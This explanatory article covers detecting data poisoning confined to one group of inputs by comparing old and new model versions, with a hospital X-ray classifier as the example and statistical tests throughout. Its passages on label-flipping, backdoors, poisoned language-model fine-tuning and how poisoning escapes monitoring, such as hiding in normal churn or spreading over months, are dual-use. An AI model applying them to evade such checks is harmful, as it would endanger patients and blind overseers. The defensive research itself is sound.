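# Detecting data poisoning confined to one region of inputs by comparing the outputs of model versions

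## Data poisoning, input regions and comparing model versions

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker may add false examples, alter genuine ones or change their labels. Some attacks make a model worse at everything, while others ruin its answers for one kind of input, such as one group of patients, and leave the rest almost unchanged, so the model's overall score barely changes. One proposed way to find such damage is to run each new version of a model and an earlier version on the same inputs, and look for a kind of input on which the two disagree more than usual.

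### A classifier that a hospital retrains every month

A hospital program that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no finding" is a classifier. To build it, engineers gather thousands of X-rays, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a classifier of this kind from a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays and then poisoned the labels of one patient group at a time.

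Patients, scanners and reporting habits change, so each month the hospital adds recent X-rays to the training data and retrains the model. Each month's trained model is called a version. This schedule is a simplification for medicine, because makers generally lock a product once regulators have authorised it, as *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out while proposing a procedure for controlled updates.

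Before a version goes into use, staff try it on a test set of X-rays with known answers that were not used in training. The headline accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the version gets right. Every X-ray counts equally, so a group with few X-rays has little effect on the result. Suppose somebody with access to the image archive changes the labels of children with pneumonia to "no finding". The next version misses sick children, but the headline accuracy barely drops because most of the test X-rays come from adults. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a similar attack on a pneumonia classifier in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. In their hypothetical scenario, written as threat modelling, an insider slips 250 to 300 poisoned images into a training set of a million during routine retraining.

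Children's X-rays are one region of the input space, which is the set of everything the classifier might receive. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives a usefully loose definition of a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other under some measure of distance. The measure can be crude, such as a distance of zero between two patients in the same age band and one between any other two. It can also come from a neural network's internal representation of images. In that case, a region is a cluster of similar images that nobody has named.

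### Four aims of poisoning

Jagielski and colleagues describe a poisoning attack by the set of inputs on which the attacker wants errors and the set on which the model should work as before. Target damage is the rise in error inside the attacked set, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. Attacks can have four aims, which differ in the inputs they affect.

An attack meant to cause errors on every kind of input is usually called availability poisoning, because it leaves the victim with a model too poor to use. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives an early case in which researchers filled "spam" training emails with words common in legitimate mail, and the spam filter began to block legitimate mail. In the hospital, the classifier would fail on patients of every kind. NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal such an attack, so finding it doesn't usually require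 comparing model versions.

Regionally concentrated poisoning targets one region of natural inputs. The attack on children's X-rays is one example. Chan and Tong (2025) describe another in *Adversarial Bias*, where they added a small share of crafted examples to training data so that a classifier treated one protected group unfairly while its general performance stayed roughly intact. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after training. In the X-ray attack, the X-ray of any child with pneumonia who comes to the hospital is an affected input, even if the attacker never saw it.

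A narrower attack targets only a few chosen inputs, perhaps the scan of one named patient. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested such attacks on models that receive their labelled examples at prediction time instead of learning from them in advance. A single false example flipped most of the individual predictions that had been correct, while performance on the other rows of the table stayed almost unchanged. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) concludes that attacks on single inputs leave no trace at the level of distributions, and that defenders should work out in advance which inputs are easiest to attack. If that is right, searching by region will seldom help against these attacks, because one altered answer among several thousand would not stand out.

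The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. NIST traces backdoors in image classifiers to BadNets, a 2017 attack whose trigger was a small patch on the image. A poisoned hospital classifier might read every ordinary X-ray correctly but label any X-ray with a certain mark in the corner as healthy. Someone has to make the affected inputs, which need not occur naturally.

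A poisoning attack on a region of inputs lies between two extremes. Jagielski and colleagues observe that it becomes an availability attack if the region covers the whole input space, and an attack on a chosen input if the region is a single point. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says that most research has studied only these extremes, and calls the cases in between a more realistic objective. The terminology reflects this neglect. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks into untargeted, targeted and backdoor, with no separate category for regions, and NIST discusses subpopulation attacks under "targeted poisoning". Readers therefore have to check whether "targeted" refers to a single input, such as one patient, or a region, such as all children.

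### What a model puts out

For each X-ray, the hospital's model gives every class a probability, such as 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.17 for no finding. These probabilities add up to one and form the output distribution for that input. The hospital's program then applies a threshold and displays only the resulting word. Two versions of the model can produce the same word from different distributions. If February's version gives a child's X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.95 and March's version gives it 0.55, both may report pneumonia. Comparing the probabilities detects this change before comparing the labels would.

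A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. If two versions generate different first words, their later probabilities are based on different texts and cannot be compared directly. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, dealt with this when they compared a base language model with a version fine-tuned on example instructions and responses. They had the base model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens, fed that same text to both models, and recorded both probability distributions at every position.

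"Output distribution" can also mean how outputs are distributed across a whole set of inputs, as in "the classifier labeled 12% of this month's X-rays as pneumonia". Such a summary leaves out which patients received which label.

### Drift, output monitoring and version comparison

Hospitals and software firms already monitor their models, but much of this monitoring can't replace a version comparison because it only watches the inputs for drift, a change over time that can happen without an attacker. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists the ordinary causes, among them new patient populations, imaging hardware and diagnostic criteria. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used the arrival of COVID-19 in X-rays as a natural test and found that performance figures alone were a poor guide to whether the inputs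 had drifted, which is a good reason to watch the inputs directly. But monitoring incoming patients would not reveal the poisoned classifier, because the model changed while the children arriving in March still resembled those who arrived in February.

Other systems track one model's outputs over time. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated this using past X-rays and two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. From a baseline period, they estimated how likely each finding was for a patient of a given age and sex. They then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds of a positive output had doubled or halved, and the system signalled when the total crossed a limit. The vendors updated neither tool during the study, so a signal suggested a change in the patients or images, or chance. In a hospital that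 retrains monthly, the patients and the model change together, so a fall in pneumonia findings could come from a mild winter or a damaged classifier. Output monitoring can also miss a drop in performance entirely. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* points out that a change in the inputs can hurt performance without altering the output distribution. A change in the model can do the same. If March's version misses some sick children and wrongly flags as many adults, the monthly number of positive findings stays the same.

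If two versions run on the same X-rays, any difference in their answers comes from the models, provided that the software around them is the same. The hospital can use last week's scans before a radiologist has confirmed any diagnoses, because the comparison does not require the correct answers. However, it does not show which version is right when they disagree.

Official advice is mostly about monitoring a single system. In joint guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025), US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies advise operators to distinguish drift from poisoning, with the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker. This rule works badly for a model retrained monthly, because each new version changes the outputs abruptly even without an attacker, and a patient attacker can spread the poison over many months.

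### The steps of the method

In the hospital, the comparison would run as follows.

1. Keep a reference version. The hospital stores an earlier version that it believes clean, in a form that still runs.
2. Run the reference version and the new version on a monitoring set. This may be a fixed collection, which makes one month comparable with the next, or a fresh sample, which follows the current patients. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* recommends "golden" datasets of trusted, verified examples for checking a model's performance, and such a set could serve here too.
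3. Measure the difference region by region. Staff divide the X-rays by age, sex, scanner or image cluster and compute, for each part, how far the two versions' outputs lie apart.
4. Compare each difference with normal churn. Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions give different outputs, whatever the cause, and clean retraining produces some of it. If successive versions usually disagree on 4% of children's X-rays and this month they disagree on 15%, the children's region stands out. If they usually disagree on 12%, it may not.
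5. Investigate the regions that stand out. Radiologists read the disputed X-rays, and engineers trace the new training data for that region.

Abtahi and colleagues propose a method close to this for their hypothetical hospital. They would run the current model version alongside the previous two, measure how often the versions disagree in normal operation, and send radiologists the cases where disagreement has risen sharply for a particular patient group. They list the computing required, the number of alarms and the rate of false alarms as open questions, and say the method has not been validated.

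Investigating a difference matters as much as measuring it, because poisoning is only one reason two versions might differ on children's X-rays. The hospital may have added a thousand good paediatric X-rays to the training data, which would make the new version better. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with language models, where harmless fine-tuning also shifts the probabilities. They therefore used the difference between models only to shortlist tasks, then searched the responses on those tasks for phrases that recurred in the fine-tuned model's output and never appeared in the base model's.

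### Four premises

The case for the method rests on four premises:

1. The damage is concentrated in a region.
2. The monitoring set reaches the damaged region.
3. The reference version is clean there.
4. The change exceeds normal churn.

If all four conditions hold, the damaged region should show an unusual difference. If any of them fails, the comparison can show nothing unusual even though the model is poisoned, so a negative result is only as reliable as the least certain condition.

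A regional search has an advantage over an overall score when the damage is concentrated. Damage spread thinly over all patients raises the difference between model versions a little everywhere, so no region stands out. The regions also have to match the damage. If a hospital divided its X-rays only by sex, the effect of an attack on children would be diluted in both groups.

Whether the monitoring set covers the poisoned region depends partly on which patients it includes. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each attack with an index that is positive when the target group's rate of missed pneumonia rises, relative to the overall rate, as the attacker flips more labels. For patients aged 0 to 20, the index was 3.85 on their own test data. The attack seemed to vanish on two outside collections, which contained no paediatric patients and gave indices of −0.87 and −0.08. Sun and colleagues assume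 that the poisoned task is among the tasks they test. Backdoors are even harder to cover, because a monitoring set of ordinary X-rays contains no triggers unless someone happens to include one.

The longer an attack has been running, the harder it is to guarantee a clean reference version. If the poison entered in January, the February and March versions may both be damaged and give the same wrong outputs for children. Abtahi and colleagues would compare three versions, which on a monthly cycle reach back only two months, but they estimate, from expert judgement, that poisoning in health care commonly goes undetected for six to twelve months. An older reference helps, but there will be more legitimate changes between the versions, which increases the churn.

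Training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same clean data still differ somewhat. This churn can hide poisoning. *When the World Lies* (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, and then ran the checks that a buyer would run on clean data. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal variation among clean models on every measure. The study used overall measures and tested backdoor attacks, so it does not settle how well a regional comparison would detect damage to natural inputs. It also found slightly larger drift in a poisoned model's predictions, but without a paired clean model for comparison, the difference was too small to distinguish from the effect of retraining. A hospital rarely has such a closely matched pair, because its February and March versions also differ by a month of new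 X-rays.

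## Theory: how average accuracy hides damage in a small region

Suppose the hospital tests its pneumonia classifier on 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 (1%) come from children. Last month's version got 10% wrong in both age groups. An attacker then poisons the children's training data, and the new version gets 60% of their X-rays wrong, but overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

### Target damage and collateral damage

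Jagielski and colleagues measure target and collateral damage by comparing two models trained with the same procedure, one on clean data and the other on the same data plus the attacker's examples. A filter function equals 1 for inputs in the attacked region and 0 for all others. Target damage is the poisoned model's error rate minus the clean model's on inputs inside the region, and collateral damage is the same difference on inputs outside it. They measure both on unseen test inputs, so high target damage means the attack works on new inputs from the region.

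A hospital has no such clean twin and must use an older version instead, but the arithmetic is the same. If *p* is the region's share of the test set, *T* the target damage and *C* the collateral damage, then

change in overall error = *p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the hospital, *p* is 0.01, *T* is 0.5 and *C* is zero, so overall error rises by 0.005 and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. Overall accuracy would not fall at all if *C* were −*pT*/(1 − *p*). Here that means an improvement of 0.505 percentage points on adults, or about 50 fewer errors among their 9,900 X-rays.

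| | X-rays | Errors, old version | Errors, new version | Errors, new version that also improved on adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 100 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Adults | 9,900 | 990 | 990 | 940 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 |

Gains and losses often cancel like this without an attacker. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used published question-by-question results to compare language models with compressed copies of themselves. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two had identical accuracy, they got different questions right. Upgrades show the same pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 6% of the problems, with a success rate at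 least 20 points lower. A rising average is therefore compatible with large losses on particular inputs, though this isn't evidence of regional damage, because those problems need not have anything in common.

### How far the damage stands out from chance

To test whether a fall of half a point is more than chance, staff can score each X-ray +1 if only the new version gets it wrong, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the change in error rate. Suppose clean versions differ in correctness on a share *d* of inputs, with as many gains as losses. The standard deviation of the scores is then √*d*, the formula Singh uses, and the standard error of their average over *n* inputs is √(*d*/*n*).

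If *d* is 5%, the standard error is about 0.22 points for all 10,000 X-rays and 2.2 points for the 100 children. The overall fall of 0.5 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, and about one clean update in forty would raise or lower accuracy by at least that much. The same damage lowers accuracy among the children by 50 points, or about 22 standard errors.

Across all *n* inputs, the damage is *pT*/√(*d*/*n*) standard errors. Within the region, which has *pn* inputs, it is *T*/√(*d*/(*pn*)) standard errors. This is 1/√*p* times the overall figure, because looking only at the region makes the effect 1/*p* times as large but the standard error only 1/√*p* times as large. The ratio is 10 for a region with 1% of the inputs, about 32 for 0.1%, and 2 for 25%.

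This ratio assumes no collateral damage and equal churn inside and outside the region. If clean versions differ on 20% of children's X-rays, the standard error there doubles to 4.5 points, so the damage is 11 standard errors instead of 22. The calculation also treats the changes on different X-rays as independent, but retraining may shift a whole region at once. And it assumes staff already know which region to examine. If they have to search hundreds of regions, some will stand out by chance.

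Much of the benefit comes from running both versions on the same X-rays. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the resulting reduction in variance "free". It occurs because two models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. If staff treated the two test results as coming from separate sets of patients, the overall standard error would be 0.42 points, and the fall in accuracy would be only 1.2 standard errors.

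### Where the normal approximation fails

Converting standard errors into probabilities relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve. This assumption fails when there are few inputs or few changed answers. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the approximation's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The interval also shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right. It would do the same in a region where two versions never differed, even if the region held only a few X-rays.

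If errors rise from one to six in a region with only 10 test X-rays, the formula gives an increase of about 7 standard errors, which has a probability below one in a trillion under a normal distribution. An exact binomial calculation gives about two in a million, assuming clean retraining produces a new error on 2.5% of inputs. That is still very strong evidence, but it depends on knowing the rate of churn from clean retraining.

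A hospital without that record could use McNemar's test, which counts only the inputs where one version is right and the other wrong. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the test's null hypothesis as changes in the two directions being equally likely. Under that hypothesis, five new errors and no corrections are like five coin tosses that all land the same way, which has a probability of 0.06 and so isn't significant at the usual 5% level. For the 100 children, 50 new errors and no corrections would be like 50 tosses that all land the same way, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the bell curve.

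The approximation can matter even in a large test set if the result is borderline. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models that scored 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gives 0.054.

Small regions also make it easy to mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that was slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 regions, with 512 test examples in each. A rule that released the update unless it found statistically significant harm accepted it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required positive evidence of acceptable performance in every region. The stricter rule needs much more data, though. In a test on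 real images of digits, it rejected every update because the test sets were too small to certify any.

### Totals and input-by-input comparison

Even without knowing the correct answers, the hospital could make a histogram of each version's outputs by counting how often it reports "pneumonia" and "no finding" over the whole monitoring set. Let *a* be the number of X-rays that change from "pneumonia" to "no finding" and *b* the number that change the other way. The total for each label changes by the difference between *a* and *b*, whereas comparing the two versions' outputs on each X-ray finds all *a* + *b* changes. If 50 X-rays change each way, the histogram stays the same although 100 answers have changed.

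A histogram of probabilities instead of labels has the same weakness. If a child's score drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and an adult's rises from 0.2 to 0.9, every bar stays the same height, no matter how narrow the bars are.

The more evenly changes in opposite directions balance, the less of them a histogram of outputs shows. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, ran an old and a new version of a heart-rhythm classifier on 4,302 recordings. The new version changed 272 positives to negatives and 35 negatives to positives, so 307 answers changed but the total number of positives fell by 237. The developers had retrained the model to reduce false alarms, so most changes went one way and a histogram would have shown most of the effect.

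An improvement on adults could offset the children's fall in accuracy, but it could not cancel their changed answers when versions are compared input by input, and it might add to the number of changes. The overall count still dilutes regional damage, however. Clean versions of the hospital's classifier disagree on about 500 of the 10,000 X-rays, including five from children. After the attack, at least 50 of the children's answers change, which brings the total to about 545. Overall churn rises by about two standard errors, from 5% to 5.45%, while the children's churn rises from 5% to at least 50%.

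The same dilution affects measures that use the full probabilities. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a test of compressed models, uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, averaged over inputs. When a child's pneumonia probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the distance is 0.40. Suppose this happens for every child's X-ray, children make up 1% of the monitoring set, and the usual distance between versions is 0.02. The average over the whole set is then 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0238. This is only 19% above the usual distance, even though the distance for children is 20 times the usual.

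In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) recommend another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, along with the share of answers that flip between correct and incorrect. This divergence has no upper limit, so a few inputs with very large values can raise the average noticeably. That may help reveal the damage if those inputs are in the affected region, but a few such inputs elsewhere would have the same effect. Whichever divergence the hospital uses, it needs the average for each region as well as for all patients.

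### Comparison with and without correct answers

Comparing versions without labels is attractive because labels are often scarce. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, note that medical labels are expensive and may not exist yet if the model predicts a future event. X-rays from live use also include every kind of patient in its real proportion.

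However, disagreement does not show whether the answers got better or worse. An update that cut the children's error rate from 60% to 10% could change the same 50 answers as the attack.

Older labels can partly show whether the new version got better or worse. Suppose the reference version's error rate in a region is *e*, and the new version disagrees with it on a share *g* of inputs there. The new version can correct at most a share *e*, because the reference was right on the rest. At least *g* − *e* of the inputs must be new errors, so the error rate must have risen by at least *g* − 2*e*. For the children, with *g* at 50% and *e* at 10%, that is a rise of at least 30 points, found without any new labels. This bound holds only if the old error rate still applies to current patients, and it is not useful when *e* is half of *g* or more.

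Comparing outputs cannot detect a change in the correct answers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that if the inputs look the same as before, any statistic computed from them will too, even if their relation to outcomes has changed. The same is true of comparing two fixed model versions, because their outputs depend only on the inputs. If doctors changed the criteria for diagnosing pneumonia in children, both versions could become wrong while still agreeing with each other.

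To compare the accuracy of two versions, a hospital needs labels only for the inputs on which they disagree. When the versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the input adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. In the worked example, radiologists would read about 545 X-rays instead of 10,000, and only about 50 to measure the change among children.

Musgrove and colleagues used this shortcut to estimate the new classifier's absolute performance, labelling only the 307 disagreements. They estimated its specificity (the share of negatives it correctly reports as negative) at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% they found on a separate, fully labelled set. But they assumed the old version's specificity was 72.7%, a figure from an earlier study, and it was 81.4% on the fully labelled set, so the close match may be partly luck.

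The shortcut also fails for some other metrics, including the F1 score, which is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of actual and predicted positives. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives a ten-item example in which either model could have the higher F1, even when the labels on the three disagreements and the total number of positives are known. The ranking depends on which of the answers the models agree on are right. The extra labelling may be modest. Across 3,200 pairs of models with 500 test items each, about 75 labels on average were enough to choose a model whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the other's.

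### Regions missing from the test set

The share *p* in the damage formula is the region's share of the test set, which may differ from its share of real patients. If the test set contains no children, *p* is zero and target damage has no effect on the result. This is why the attack on young patients seemed to vanish in Kulkarni and colleagues' two outside collections. The share can also be zero by chance, since a random sample of 1,000 X-rays has a 37% probability of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of patients.

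A region may also be unlabelled in the data. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. When a radiologist labelled the fractures by type, the model was found to have detected only 90% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures. No attacker was involved, but poisoning aimed at subtle fractures would be just as hard to see in the overall detection rate. Comparing model versions on such a group requires the same labels or a way to find the group automatically.

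### Regions that were already inaccurate

Error cannot exceed 100%, so a region with 60% error can suffer at most 40 points of target damage. An attack can also do serious harm with no target damage. For example, an old version might do no better than chance on 100 children, half of them with pneumonia, missing 25 sick children and wrongly flagging 25 healthy ones. A poisoned version that reports "no finding" for everyone misses all 50 sick children and flags no healthy ones, so the error rate is still 50%.

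McNemar's test would not detect the change either, because there are 25 new errors and 25 corrections. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* uses a measure that works better here, the share of the region that receives the label the attacker wants, which doubles from 50% to 100%. The defender may not know which label that is, but comparing the two versions input by input would still show that the answer changed for half of the children.

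### Errors at the threshold and a stable ROC-AUC

Many medical studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. It therefore depends only on how the model ranks patients. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) note in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the curve unchanged. But a hospital has to act on a fixed threshold, and such a transformation can change which patients score above it.

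In the final round of retraining a sepsis predictor, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately added 25,000 samples with corrupted labels and features, about half of the training set. On a fixed test set, the share of sepsis cases the model caught fell from 82.4% to 42.8%, while ROC-AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912. The corruption was far larger than a small regional attack and wasn't confined to one group, but a summary metric can hide damage at any scale.

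ROC-AUC also dilutes damage in a small region, because it is an average over all sick patients of the share of healthy patients who score lower. If children are 1% of the sick patients, changing only the sick children's scores can lower it by at most 0.01. Computing ROC-AUC for children alone removes the dilution but may still not reveal the damage. If the new version halves every child's score, the children's order and ROC-AUC stay the same, but a sick child whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 now falls below a threshold of 0.5. The share of sick children detected at the hospital's actual threshold would reveal this, as would a comparison of the two versions' scores for each child.

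## Theory: finding where two versions' outputs differ

The attack on the hospital's classifier is obvious once staff compare the two versions on children's X-rays, but they may have no reason to single out children. They then have to search many groups of patients, and if they search enough groups, some will look unusual by chance. Whether the search succeeds depends mainly on how many inputs from the damaged region the monitoring set contains, and on whether any group searched roughly matches that region.

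### Measuring the difference on one input

The simplest measure of how two versions' outputs differ on an input is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. It takes one run of each version, and the counts of ones can be used in exact statistical tests. However, it stays at 0 when the predicted probability that a child has pneumonia falls from 0.95 to 0.55, because the label doesn't change. Total variation distance is 0.40 for that fall. It takes the same two runs but requires the predicted probabilities.

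Total variation depends only on the size of a change. A diagnosis whose probability rises from 0.1% to 5% has become 50 times as likely, yet the distance is 0.049, the same as for a rise from 50% to 54.9%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the first change more weight. For two output distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

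where KL(*P* ‖ *M*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) over the possible outputs. The first change comes to 0.022 bits and the second to 0.0017, a ratio of about 13. The maximum is 1 bit, so a few extreme inputs can't dominate a region's average.

Free text is harder, because even one version rarely gives the same answer twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, draw several answers from each model and check whether answers from different models resemble each other less than answers from the same model do. They designed the test for customers who suspect that a provider has changed the model behind a service, but it works equally well for two versions that a developer owns. It needs a kernel, which is a score for how similar two texts are. The maximum mean discrepancy is then

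MMD = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer)

Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. If two answers from the same version match at 40% of positions on average, and answers from different versions match at 30%, the discrepancy is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. To test whether a discrepancy of 0.2 is larger than chance would produce, staff can shuffle the answers between the versions many times and count how often the shuffled discrepancy is at least as large.

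Most of the computation goes into generating text. With 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and about 10 answers per prompt from each model, Gao and colleagues detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that uses one answer per prompt from the model under suspicion but typically 100 from the reference model.

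Gao and colleagues' kernel only compares answers to the same prompt. The test's total is therefore an average over prompts, and staff can also average over only the prompts in one region. But the kernel gives every token the same weight, so a dangerous change to a drug dose might count as only one changed position in 50. If the answers can be checked automatically, the checker can serve as the kernel, and the test then compares accuracy.

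In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the code, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on one subject had shifted the outputs on another, so a difference in a region is weak evidence that the region was the target. Staff have to look for regions that differ more than the rest.

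### Regions chosen in advance

The easiest regions to test are those that staff can list beforehand, such as the classes a model predicts, patient groups or topics. BaFFLe, a defence for models that many parties train together, uses classes. If correct answers are available, staff can apply an exact paired test in each region. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided McNemar's test because they only want to detect deterioration. If *b* answers change from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

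The calculation takes little compute, and most of the work is in labelling the inputs on which the versions disagree. Without labels, staff can still count the disagreements in each region and compare that count with the region's usual number between versions, if they have a record of earlier versions.

Testing many regions requires a stricter threshold. At the usual 5% level, 1,000 undamaged regions would produce up to about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each region must reach a p-value of 0.00005. For a one-sided test, this raises the threshold from 1.6 standard errors to 3.9. The difference for the hospital's children, about 22 standard errors, would still exceed that threshold.

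A more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most 0.05 × *k*/1,000, and reports those *k* regions. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) combines it with exact McNemar tests in an analysis of 408 comparisons, most of them on 500 prompts. The procedure helps most when many regions have changed. If an attack damages 20 regions, a p-value of 0.001 can be enough, but if it damages only one, that region's p-value generally has to be at most 0.00005, as under Bonferroni. The choice of correction therefore makes little difference for concentrated poisoning.

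Some correction is still necessary, and so is pairing the inputs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about which model is better held up only when the analysis used both.

### The smallest detectable region

In the earlier example, a region has 10 monitored inputs, five of them newly wrong and none corrected. Its one-sided p-value is 0.03, far above 0.00005. Even if the new version got all 10 inputs wrong after the old one got them all right, the p-value would fall only to about 0.001. With 1,000 regions, a one-sided McNemar test needs at least 15 flips in the same direction, so it can never flag a region with fewer than 15 monitored inputs.

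A hospital can do better if it knows how often clean retraining produces new errors. If this churn rate is 2.5%, the exact binomial probability is two in a million, which passes the test. If the rate in this region is really 5%, the probability is about 60 in a million, which just fails. The result for a small region can therefore depend on a churn rate that staff have to estimate from very few inputs.

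For larger regions, the power formula of Kübler and colleagues gives a rough answer. Let *m* be the number of monitored inputs in the region, *δ* the rise in its error rate, *f* the share of its inputs that flip, and *z* the threshold in standard errors. The signal is *δ*√(*m*/*f*) standard errors on average. To detect the damage 80% of the time, the signal has to exceed the threshold by 0.84, so

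*m* = (*z* + 0.84)² × *f*/*δ*²

The table applies this to a region where clean retraining flips 5% of inputs, half in each direction, and the attack adds its damage to these flips.

| Rise in error | Inputs needed if staff test one region | Inputs needed if staff test 1,000 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 14 | 50 |
| 20 points | 40 | 140 |
| 10 points | 90 | 340 |
| 5 points | 250 | 900 |

If the region makes up 0.1% of a randomly sampled monitoring set, detecting even damage of 50 points takes a set of about 50,000 inputs, of which only about 50 come from the region. Oversampling rare groups greatly reduces the number of inputs needed, but staff have to know which groups those are.

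Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the work. Since only flips carry any signal, they recommend removing examples that are unlikely to flip. They cut one benchmark almost in half this way while keeping most of the examples that did flip. This makes sense for checking models that engineers have compressed to run faster, which is their purpose, but it is risky as a defence against poisoning. An X-ray that every clean version classifies correctly with high confidence is unlikely to flip, so it would be removed. But it could be a clear case of pneumonia in a child, which an attacker might want the next version to miss.

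### Clusters, slices and scans

When nobody can list the right regions, staff can generate candidates from the data. One way is to pass every input through a neural network, take the internal numbers that represent it, and group inputs whose numbers are close. A standard algorithm such as *k*-means groups tens of thousands of inputs in minutes. Staff then treat each cluster as a region and apply the same paired test and correction as before. Repeating the clustering with 20, 100 and 500 clusters gives candidates of different sizes.

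Staff can also search recorded attributes. A decision tree splits the monitoring set on the attribute that gives the largest difference in disagreement rates, then repeats this within each part. It is fast but can miss damage that appears only when two attributes combine. Slice search is more thorough because it tests every combination of attribute values up to a set number of conditions. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 9,920 slices defined by one, two or three conditions. Neither method can find a region defined by something that wasn't recorded, such as the subtle hip fractures in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study before a radiologist labelled them.

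Scan statistics come from the study of disease clusters, as Landa, Qu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions*. An epidemiologist might draw circles of many sizes around every town on a map, count the cases in each, and take the most extreme count. To find out how extreme the largest count would be if the cases were spread by chance, the epidemiologist shuffles the data and repeats the whole scan. When circles overlap heavily, this works better than a Bonferroni correction, which treats two nearly identical circles as two separate chances of a false alarm. For model versions, the cases are inputs on which the versions disagree. Large circles can detect a weak effect because they contain more inputs, while small ones are better suited to intense local damage.

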